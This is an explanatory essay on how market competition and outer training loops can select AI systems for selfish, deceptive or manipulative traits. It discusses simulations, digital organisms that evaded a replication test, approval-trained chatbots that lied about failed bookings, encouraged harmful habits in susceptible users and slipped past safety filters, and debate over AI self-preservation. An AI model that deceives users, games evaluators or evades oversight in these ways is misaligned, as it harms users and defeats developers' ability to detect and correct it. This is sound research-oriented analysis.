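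A rationale for the chatbot's sad goodbyes has to pass the same kind of test. The company could remove only the goodbyes and see whether retention falls. If it does, the trait spread because it brings people back. That rationale is free-floating only if no one at the company had thought of it.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already subject to natural selection and that it will make the most influential of them selfish. He begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

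Hendrycks thinks AI plainly meets all three conditions for natural selection. Firms and armies want different things, so they will customise many agents. New versions resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, imitate successful rivals and reuse designs and data, and this counts as inheritance even without exact copying. Some versions also get copied more than others. An accurate or cheap system spreads, but so does one that only seems useful. If one AI is easy to switch off and another has become part of a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to keep the second. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agrees with Hendrycks up to this point.

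Hendrycks claims that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an organism's or an AI's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention. The lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal, the fluke's next host, will eat it. Evolution sometimes produces altruism, but Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that usually produce it won't help humans. Animals return favours while both sides gain, but humans may have little to offer AIs that outperform them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs.

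Competition between firms and between armies creates the pressure. In a hypothetical scenario, one company tells its agents not to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options and do better. Human overseers check the agents' work at first, but after months without a serious mistake they stop, because checking costs money. Companies that refuse to hand over decisions to agents lose business to companies that hand them over.

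Much of the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes needs no strategic awareness. He says an AI may put people out of work, and so be selfish in his sense, without knowing what a human is. But the later stages of his account involve agents that understand power, deliberately manipulate their overseers and persuade them not to deactivate anything.

He supports the generality of the three conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

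change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + mean of (w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a version has, w is how many copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a version and its descendants. The covariance term captures selection, and the other term captures changes in the trait from parent to offspring, including any that developers make.

Suppose that half of the chatbots in use score 0.2 on a scale of how strongly they foster dependence, the other half score 0.4, and the higher-scoring half leave 10% more copies. The covariance is 0.005 and w̄ is 1.05, so selection raises the average score from 0.3 to about 0.305. If developers also train each new version to score 0.01 lower than its parent, the average falls to about 0.295. A reduction of about 0.005 would hold the average steady.

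So even if AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, selfish traits need not accumulate if developers push the other way.

### Did AI need to evolve?

Some researchers think the comparison between living things and AI systems fails from the start. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have a survival instinct because their ancestors needed one, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so did not need to develop it. They also argued that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

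Carlsmith replies that this misses the main argument for expecting AI to seek power, which rests on how useful power is, not on human nature. He adds that some training does resemble evolution, citing large environments in which many agents learn by competing and the league of rival players that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

He also describes software that did evolve. In simulations by David Ackley and Michael Littman, agents could hide in trees to avoid predators. They evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. Selection had given these agents a habit that normally kept them alive, but no concept of survival that could have led them to abandon it when it became fatal.

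But Carlsmith thinks one version of the objection is stronger. Developers can deliberately train systems not to seek power, whereas humans evolved without any such training. If this training turns out to be easy, we can learn little from the human example.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees with Carlsmith about the usefulness of survival. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked him whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. Boudry disagrees. He points out that a chess program has the goal of checkmate in a loose sense, yet never resists being switched off one move before winning, because its goal applies only inside the game. He thinks designers should give all AI systems conditional,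 time-limited goals.

Both men are discussing what a system with goals would work out for itself. The outer-loop argument doesn't require that reasoning, but it does require selection. LeCun's premise that AI has not undergone selection is hard to maintain once products compete for users. A defender of LeCun's conclusion would do better to accept that selection happens and ask who does the selecting.

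### Domestication

Boudry and Simon Friederich take this approach in *The Selfish Machine?*, which they wrote partly to test each other's views. Friederich, also a philosopher, is much more worried about AI than Boudry is. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions are a bare minimum, and dog breeding meets them too.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring are accurate but imperfect copies of their parents, small changes have small effects, and success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread better than others but they rarely mutate. AI development also departs from the clear cases. Developers borrow freely from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch.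 Most importantly, people with some idea of the consequences choose which variants to make and which to keep.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI is subject to natural selection, but he bases his conclusion about selfishness on what blind selection does to wild animals. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people or prevent it from breeding. This selection also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but it works against aggression.

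In biology, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard today's AI is domesticated. People decide which systems to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other models. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domestication with safety, because the breeders' wishes determine the result. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

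They consider whether an AI might understand the selection criteria and hide its selfishness in order to be selected. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so this can't explain where selfishness comes from. To count as Darwinian, the trait would also have to grow a little in each of many generations without prompting developers to select against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

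Hendrycks anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection and rejected it. He argued that although people nominally make the choices, competition dictates them, so most industrial AI development amounts to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that planes have become ever safer under fierce competition, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry extends the point to rival states, which want powerful AI but not AI that turns on its makers.

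Aviation is a favourable example, however, because everyone can see a crash, nobody wants one, and investigators can usually trace the cause. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may feel well served by it and give it a high rating.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because its uses are so varied, and that developers don't understand how their systems work inside. They reply that breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some experiments went wrong, as when crops turned out to be poisonous, but the breeding was never blind in the way that favours selfishness.

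### Breeders get what they measure

The history of breeding only partly supports this reply. In the 1960s American breeders developed the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained high levels of solanine, a natural toxin they had not selected for. They withdrew it in 1970.

Laying hens are a harder case for Boudry and Friederich, because the unwanted trait was aggression. Commercial breeders chose hens by how many eggs each bird laid. When farmers housed the descendants several to a cage, the birds pecked one another, often to death, and the industry commonly trimmed their beaks in response. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages by how well the group did. Within a few generations, annual deaths in his cages fell from about two-thirds of the birds to less than a tenth, and egg production rose. The commercial breeders had controlled reproduction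 completely and had never wanted violent hens, but their measure left out what each bird did to the others.

Dogs may have evolved sad-looking eyes because of how people respond to them. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which makes their eyes look larger and sadder, while wolves have little or none of it. Bridget Waller and colleagues had earlier found that shelter dogs found homes sooner if they made this movement more often. Kaminski's team dissected only a few animals, and shelters usually neuter dogs, so quick adoption doesn't itself produce more puppies. Still, it is plausible that people kept and fed dogs with sad eyes for thousands of years without realising that the expression influenced them.

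Boudry and Friederich mention what Darwin called unconscious selection, which covers these cases better than deliberate breeding does. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals and change the breed without intending to. A company that releases whichever version scores best in an A/B test is doing much the same. It can aim to increase retention without foreseeing that it is also selecting for sad goodbyes.

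Boudry and Friederich also warn against crediting replicators with schemes. They consider it gratuitous to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by making the dog irresistibly cute, because breeders chose the floppy ears and fluffy fur on purpose and knew why. This is a good rule, but it applies less well to dogs' eyebrows. Where no breeder had the reason for a trait in mind, Dennett's free-floating rationale still helps explain it.

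*Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) says that human designers have selected for obsequiousness in ChatGPT and other language models, and correctly treats this as an example of domestication. But flattery also gives a chatbot influence over its users, which makes it the obvious candidate for the kind of trait the outer-loop argument predicts. It doesn't need to be hidden from developers, because they are measuring users' approval. This weakens the argument that a harmful trait could build up over generations only if developers failed to respond.

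Breeding also provides evidence that people can correct such mistakes. The Lenape potato was withdrawn after about three years, and Muir's hens improved quickly once he measured the right thing. In both cases the harm was easy to count. Dead hens also cost farmers money, whereas the chatbot's goodbyes help the company keep its users.

Boudry complicates his own case by arguing that domestication has changed animals only superficially, so that sheep and pigs still kick and bleat when distressed after thousands of years of breeding. AI systems have no wild ancestors from which to inherit such behaviour, which favours LeCun, but they do learn from text by people who lie, plead and fear death. Boudry accepts that models can act out such behaviour whatever they "really" want, and he thinks this is reason enough to keep today's agents away from people's email and bank accounts. It also means that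 selection need not produce self-protective behaviour from nothing, because the variants may already have some.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour those best at persisting, and these might well resist attempts to switch them off. They compare this with domestic animals that escape and go feral. Boudry concludes that governments should probably ban self-replicating AI. Friederich came away from the collaboration less worried about evolution but still worried about other routes to disaster.

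Blind selection may not return if AI systems take over their own development, because they could choose their successors with foresight, perhaps more than human breeders have. That offers humans little comfort, since the AIs would be the ones using that foresight.

Humans can also lose some control over reproduction without any escape. Boudry and Friederich describe house cats as only partly domesticated, because most roam freely and choose their own mates. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are similar in some ways. People still make every copy, but no single developer can remove a trait from all the copies, and a variant that people enjoy using can keep spreading after its original developer has abandoned it.

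## Simulations: an outer loop finds strategies its learners do not seek

When a real product starts keeping its users by methods nobody asked for, it is hard to tell which part of the process found those methods, because training, staff decisions and the market all change at once. A simulation can keep everything fixed except one loop. Krueger and colleagues took simple learners whose training counted only the current step, kept their scoring rule the same, and added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Any resulting change in the learners' behavior is due to the added loop.

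### Hidden and revealed incentives

A learner's behaviour sometimes changes the data it later receives. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, and it isn't always bad. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the collisions it predicts become rarer. The shift is a problem when it raises the learner's score in a way the designers did not want, as when the news recommender drives away its less predictable readers.

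A learner may ignore an incentive of this kind because its training hides it. But a revealed incentive, one that a capable and experienced learner would act on, may also have no effect if the learner is too small, has too little data or is unlucky. So if a recommender leaves its readers alone, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the recommender may just be weak.

To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote two "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. The tests are simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it. In both, a learner can improve its later scores by accepting a lower score now, and it passes if it does not make this trade.

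Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour it would encourage, so a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' opinions may still change some by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to an incentive to keep opinions as they are, because good arguments also change people's minds.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the test, a learner plays each round against its own previous move.

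| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating gives a reward 1/2 lower than defecting. But it puts the learner in the bottom row for the next round, where both rewards are higher by 1. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages -1/2.

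The researchers set the learner's discount factor, the weight its training gives to later rewards, to zero. Such a learner should defect. Defection is the good outcome in this test because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the conditions the learner will meet later, and the designers want to rule out that kind of strategy.

The learner consists of a single number, which fixes the probability p that it cooperates. Its training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely if a high reward came with it. On average the learner's reward per step is

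(p − 1)/2

because it gains 1 if it cooperated on the previous step (probability p), pays 1/2 if it cooperates now (also probability p), and loses a fixed 1/2 every time. The average therefore rises with p. With a discount factor of zero, however, REINFORCE registers only the cost of cooperating now, so it pushes p down.

Population-based training scores each learner by its reward on the last step of an interval. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 on that step, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Any single score is noisy, but over many rounds the cooperators score higher on average, and the outer loop replaces the defectors' numbers with theirs. This happens whether a cooperator got its number from its random starting value or from a chance fluctuation in training.

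Between rounds of copying, REINFORCE keeps pushing p down at a rate proportional to p × (1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A learner that rarely defects gets little of the experience that would teach it to defect, and selection can keep p that high.

Selection can spread a learner's habits directly because each copy keeps the learner's weights as well as its settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, found that copying both worked better than copying only the weights or only the settings. Engineers therefore have a good reason to keep copying the weights.

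Without the outer loop, the learners passed the test, and their behaviour almost never reflected the hidden incentive. Adding the loop often made them fail if the population was large and the interval between rounds of copying was short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator for the outer loop to preserve and copy, and shorter intervals give the loop more chances to do so.

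### The prediction test

The other test uses predictions instead of moves. The learner predicts two random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest average loss on any single step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's average loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss. Gradient descent responds only to the current loss, so it pulls the prediction back towards zero.

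Plain gradient descent passed this test, but large populations under population-based training often failed it, even though the loss function was the same. The two tests use different inner-loop learning methods and quite different tasks, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of REINFORCE or of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Selection after every step

The outer loop's longer time horizon doesn't fully explain the result. The learners in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated when the outer loop copied after every step, which made its horizon no longer than theirs.

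Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is probably receiving the higher rewards of the bottom row. Selecting on the present reward therefore favours learners that tend to cooperate, even though cooperating now lowers that reward.

In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 because its previous move was cooperative, and the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because its previous move was a defection, while the new copy earns 1/2. They conclude that this cycle repeats, which leaves most of the population cooperating. If we work through one more step, defection does even worse. Both defectors earn −1/2 because they defected on the previous step, the three cooperators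 earn 0, and the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

In the reverse case, a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, and the outer loop overwrites it at once. With a longer interval between selections it would survive, because by the last step it would be earning 0 while the others earned −1/2. So in this simplified version, selection after every step can preserve cooperation but cannot start it. The learners in the experiments began with a random mix of habits, so there was always some cooperation to preserve.

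To check that a longer view and the correlation can each produce cooperation alone, the researchers looked for algorithms with only one of these properties. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last several steps. The learners cooperated when this total covered more than one step, but not when it covered only one.

They used Q-learning for the correlation, with no outer loop. The learner tracks the average reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average, but picks at random 10% of the time. If its previous move were a coin toss, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would settle on defecting. But in practice its previous move is usually the same as its present one. When the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting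 and earns 1/2 once, then −1/2 repeatedly, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating and it switches back.

In 3 of the 5 runs that the main paper shows, the Q-learner failed in this way and cooperated 80–90% of the time. It failed in 10 of all 30 runs, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it failed only because they had initialized it with an invented memory of defecting and losing 1/2, and with cooperation as its previous move. Without that start it always learned to defect. The result is therefore fragile, but it shows that setting a discount factor to zero does not guarantee a learner that ignores the future, even when nothing selects among learners.

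*Scheming AIs* makes a related distinction about large models. Carlsmith argues that the span of time that matters for a model's goals is the one over which training actually pressures it to optimise, which may differ from what engineers call an episode. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the nominal span is one step. A developer who read only the learner's settings would get the actual span wrong. To find it, they would have to examine the whole training process, including any step that selects among the systems it produces.

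### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the outer loop. They give each learner its own copy of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2 in reward, but the extra reward goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. Cooperators now score worse than defectors, so the outer loop stops favouring them. There must be more learners than steps between rounds of copying, so that the outer loop compares scores before any learner returns to an environment it has improved.

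Context swapping brought the results of both tests back almost to the level of the plain learners, and the Q-learner then passed in every run. It worked less well with small populations and short intervals between copying. With 10 learners and copying after every step, up to 20% of moves remained cooperative.

For the imaginary chatbot that keeps users through sad goodbyes, context swapping would mean giving each user a different version every day. If one version made people dependent, they would return to other versions, so it would gain no advantage in the comparison. But users would probably dislike a chatbot that kept changing, and the company could no longer measure what it wants to know, which is how well each version keeps customers over a month.

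### A simulated news service

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, but they include no users. Krueger and colleagues therefore simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article type in the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The top article raises that user type's interest in similar articles. It also changes the type's loyalty in proportion to how much the article interests them, and loyal types visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article each user will click.

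The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. The outer loop made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. In a typical run, only one user type was left after a few hundred steps.

Better recommenders might simply have more influence on their users, so the researchers also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. The outer loop produced more drift than ordinary training in both users' interests and the mix of users when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. The threshold is hard to interpret, however, because users who have become alike are easier to predict, so high accuracy may be partly a result of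 the drift.

Context swapping did not help here. It mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it had no significant effect on drift when there was one. The researchers think it doesn't suit this environment. Once the copies of the environment hold different users, the best recommendations differ too, so a learner that keeps moving between copies has no stable task.

The researchers found that copying the most accurate learners increased a drift they had built into the simulation. They don't claim to have discovered that recommenders change people. The result held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

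### Digital organisms that failed to replicate

Krueger's team designed tests to catch a particular strategy. In an earlier case, selection produced a strategy that the experimenter was trying to prevent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs, including Charles Ofria of Michigan State University.

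Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations, which required keeping their replication rates constant. So he paused the system whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

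Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been supplying the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so a fast mutant appeared not to replicate at all. Lehman and colleagues liken this to playing dead in front of a predator.

Mutations have no aim, so the test itself must have produced this behavior. Suppose that 1,000 mutants replicate faster than their parents, and that one of them also happens to halt on the test's inputs. The test deletes the other 999. The survivor goes back into a population of slower organisms and soon outgrows them, and its descendants pass every later test in the same way. Without the test, halting on certain inputs would have given an organism no advantage. Because the test removed every fast mutant that replicated normally, it selected very strongly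 for those that halted.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. That helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test, and can then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by replacing the separate test with tracking of replication rates along each lineage, and deleting in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

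Nothing in these programs represented Ofria or his purpose. Selection could produce the halting trick because the test was repeated at every mutation, and it could not have prepared the organisms for a check they had never encountered. As with the opossum, the behaviour fits how an observer judges, although the organism has no model of the observer.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) lists the organisms as a case in which an evaluator was deceived although nobody had designed the deception and the software may not have been strategic. In its other examples, people designed the deception. Some smartphones run software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks, and HP printers accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later update. An evaluator who saw only the test results could not have told whether the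 deception had evolved or been designed.

In another story in the collection, a system for repairing faulty programs scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave every candidate perfect marks, although they were still broken. The candidate had changed the conditions under which the scorer judged it, like a recommender that changes its readers, but its rivals gained just as much. Selection cannot favour a trait that benefits everyone equally, which is why context swapping works. In this case, though, deleting the files had already damaged the scoring.

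These anecdotes cannot show how often such things happen, because the organisers published 32 of the 90 submissions they received and chose them partly for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues do say that digital evolution probably surprises them most often through a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. The stories may also understate the problem, because they include only tricks that somebody noticed, as Ofria did when he saw a rising line where he expected a flat one.

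### Work since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the hidden-incentive tests, but training methods with the same structure remain in use. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) describes a system that, in each round, trains two branches of a model from the same parent and then decides which state the next round starts from.

Recent theoretical work has focused on selection for deception. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* simulates models that each hold a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, but only the test score affects how many descendants a model has. When score and value were unrelated, about 35% of beliefs after selection were harmful but good for the score, compared with the 25% one would expect without selection. When score and value matched perfectly, the share was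 zero. Selection removed the beliefs that scored badly but could not separate harmful high-scoring beliefs from good ones.

In the same simulation, revising the questions to target common deceptive beliefs was not an effective remedy on its own, and it slightly lowered the models' true value. Making the test track value more closely reduced deception but also reduced the scores. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, lowering the share of deceptive beliefs by about nine percentage points without a significant loss in scores. Because the simulation represents beliefs as independent numbers, it can illustrate how selection behaves but cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in real systems.

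*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Harris assumes that this allocation, which defines a system's fitness, has a ceiling, and that every system has at least a fixed chance of producing a faithful copy of itself that goes on copying itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any line can reach. If fitness is the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently, selection maximises both, because their sum can reach its maximum only when each does. The model leaves out communication between systems and any response to human behaviour, and Harris thinks it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs in this setting.

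He suggests replacing human judgment with automatic, objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. He thinks this would not stop systems from exploiting flaws in the criteria, but it could remove the selection for deceiving people. Ofria's case makes this less reassuring, because his test was automatic and measured a plain number, and the organisms still evolved behaviour that concealed what he was trying to measure.

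In experiments with language-model agents, the agent often does the searching itself. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. An agent reviewed a bidding session, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of one model, Alibaba's Qwen, rose from 12% to 56%, and its false claims became more frequent. But the agent could read the whole contest and reason about how to win, so the search was not blind. The models had also made false claims in at least 84% of single-bid sessions before any revision, so the revisions did not introduce the lying. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports other failures in agents that update themselves, including weaker safety behaviour and the gaming of feedback after deployment.

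### From toy learners to large models

The hidden-incentive tests show that adding an outer loop can be enough to change what a learner does. They give little evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model, which differs from the test setups in some ways that would strengthen the effect and others that would weaken it.

The outer loop in the tests selects fairly weakly in each round. Replacing the worst fifth of the population with copies of the best fifth shifts the population by about 0.28 nats of KL divergence. Picking the best of 16 versions shifts it by 1.84 nats, more than six times as much. A company could therefore match many rounds of population-based training with a few careful product trials. But in the prisoner's dilemma the learner has only one parameter, so all the selection acts on cooperation. Versions of a commercial model differ in thousands of ways at once,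 and most of the selection would fall on traits unrelated to influence over users.

The tests were also harder than real conditions because cooperating lowered the learner's reward by 1/2 on every step, so its own training discouraged the behaviour that the outer loop favoured. A sad goodbye may not lower a chatbot's ratings for single replies, in which case even weak selection could spread it.

None of these learners could understand a user, an experimenter or a test, so the results cannot show whether selecting large models would favour planning or only more habits. Experiments with language models trained on users' approval provide more direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples in which OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning, noted during evaluations that it was probably being tested. Ofria's organisms responded to a test with no concept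 of being tested. Either process can produce good behaviour under test and different behaviour elsewhere, so a developer cannot tell from test scores alone whether a large model recognises the test or only responds to it.

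## Experiments with language models rewarded for approval

The learner in the prisoner's dilemma test had a single number to adjust, whereas a language model begins approval training already able to hold a conversation, having learned from text that included sales copy, political speeches and stories about liars. If it ends up manipulating its users, the strategy may have originated in approval training, or approval training may only have brought out something the model had learned from that text.

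### Training on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on ratings from simulated users. They posted the paper in November 2024, five months before the ChatGPT update that OpenAI trained partly on users' clicks. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training.

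In each round, the current model answered a batch of opening messages, and a second language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then applied KTO, a training method that needs only replies labelled good or bad, and began the next round with the updated model. An earlier version of the experiment instead trained the model to imitate the best conversations, which is close to pure selection. It gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

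The conversations lasted one or two turns and came in four kinds. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and others asked for advice about trying one. A third group wanted to book a flight or a table, but the booking software always failed and the user could not see the error. The rest asked about politics.

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged violence and drug use and agreed with extreme political views. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicines from her workplace to pay for them. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. When a booking failed, it often claimed the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.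 Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

The advice conversations come closest to the hidden incentives in the simulations. The researchers assumed that users who took up the harmful habit would enjoy it at first and rate the model's later replies more highly, so the model's score depended partly on what it had persuaded the user to do. After training, the model left out the drawbacks, and users took up the habit much more often. But the score covered the whole conversation, so the incentive was not hidden from the model. Williams and colleagues accept that their assumption about users is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the experiment provides little evidence about influence that is rewarded only weeks later.

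### Singling out susceptible users

Most people would probably not approve of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so the researchers made only some of the users with harmful habits susceptible, meaning that they would reward such encouragement. Each user had a short profile, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The profiles of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others sound advice.

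If the model had to treat all users alike, the other 98% would protect the susceptible 2%, because encouragement that pleases the 2% and appals everyone else lowers the average rating. A model that can adapt its replies to each user's profile can get high ratings from both groups. A company that trained a model this way would see satisfaction rise, and nearly all the conversations its staff sampled would look fine. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

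The model could sometimes identify susceptible users without a profile. In one variation, half the users were susceptible and both kinds opened with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

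They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but not always. In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the filter caught most of the bad replies, yet the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers had even told the filter that hiding an error from the user counted as deception. Ofria's test had the same effect on his digital organisms, favouring the variants it could not detect.

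Standard tests of flattery and toxic language mostly failed to flag the trained models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm.

### What the model wrote about its reasons

Williams and colleagues did not have models write out their reasoning during training. After training a model with 10% susceptible users, they asked it to think in a scratchpad that users could not see, and compared what it wrote about susceptible and independent versions of the same person. The model nearly always justified harmful replies by saying they were for the user's own good. Quite often it proposed to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own good, and in rare cases it gave a harmful motive without that justification.

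The written reasoning sometimes represented the manipulation. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In some cases the reasoning misdescribed the user's situation in a way that made the rewarded reply look right. The researchers called this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for arguing towards a conclusion one already favours.

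Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, followed this up with models that wrote out their reasoning throughout training. They rewarded one model for recommending safe options, then gave it written principles that called for risky ones. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them in its reasoning to support the safe option. A model rewarded for recommending risky options twisted the opposite principles in the same way. Because the arguments changed with the reward, they look more like a product of the training than the source of the behaviour. Penalising a model for misbehaviour that shows in its reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning, according to earlier work they cite. What a model writes is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about whether it plans to manipulate anyone.

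### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for customers, voters and readers, using two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of about a thousand real product descriptions. It also wrote pairs of campaign statements from politicians' biographies and pairs of social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, chose between the two messages in each pair. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

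Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on new material, and another model checked the messages against their sources. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
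| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

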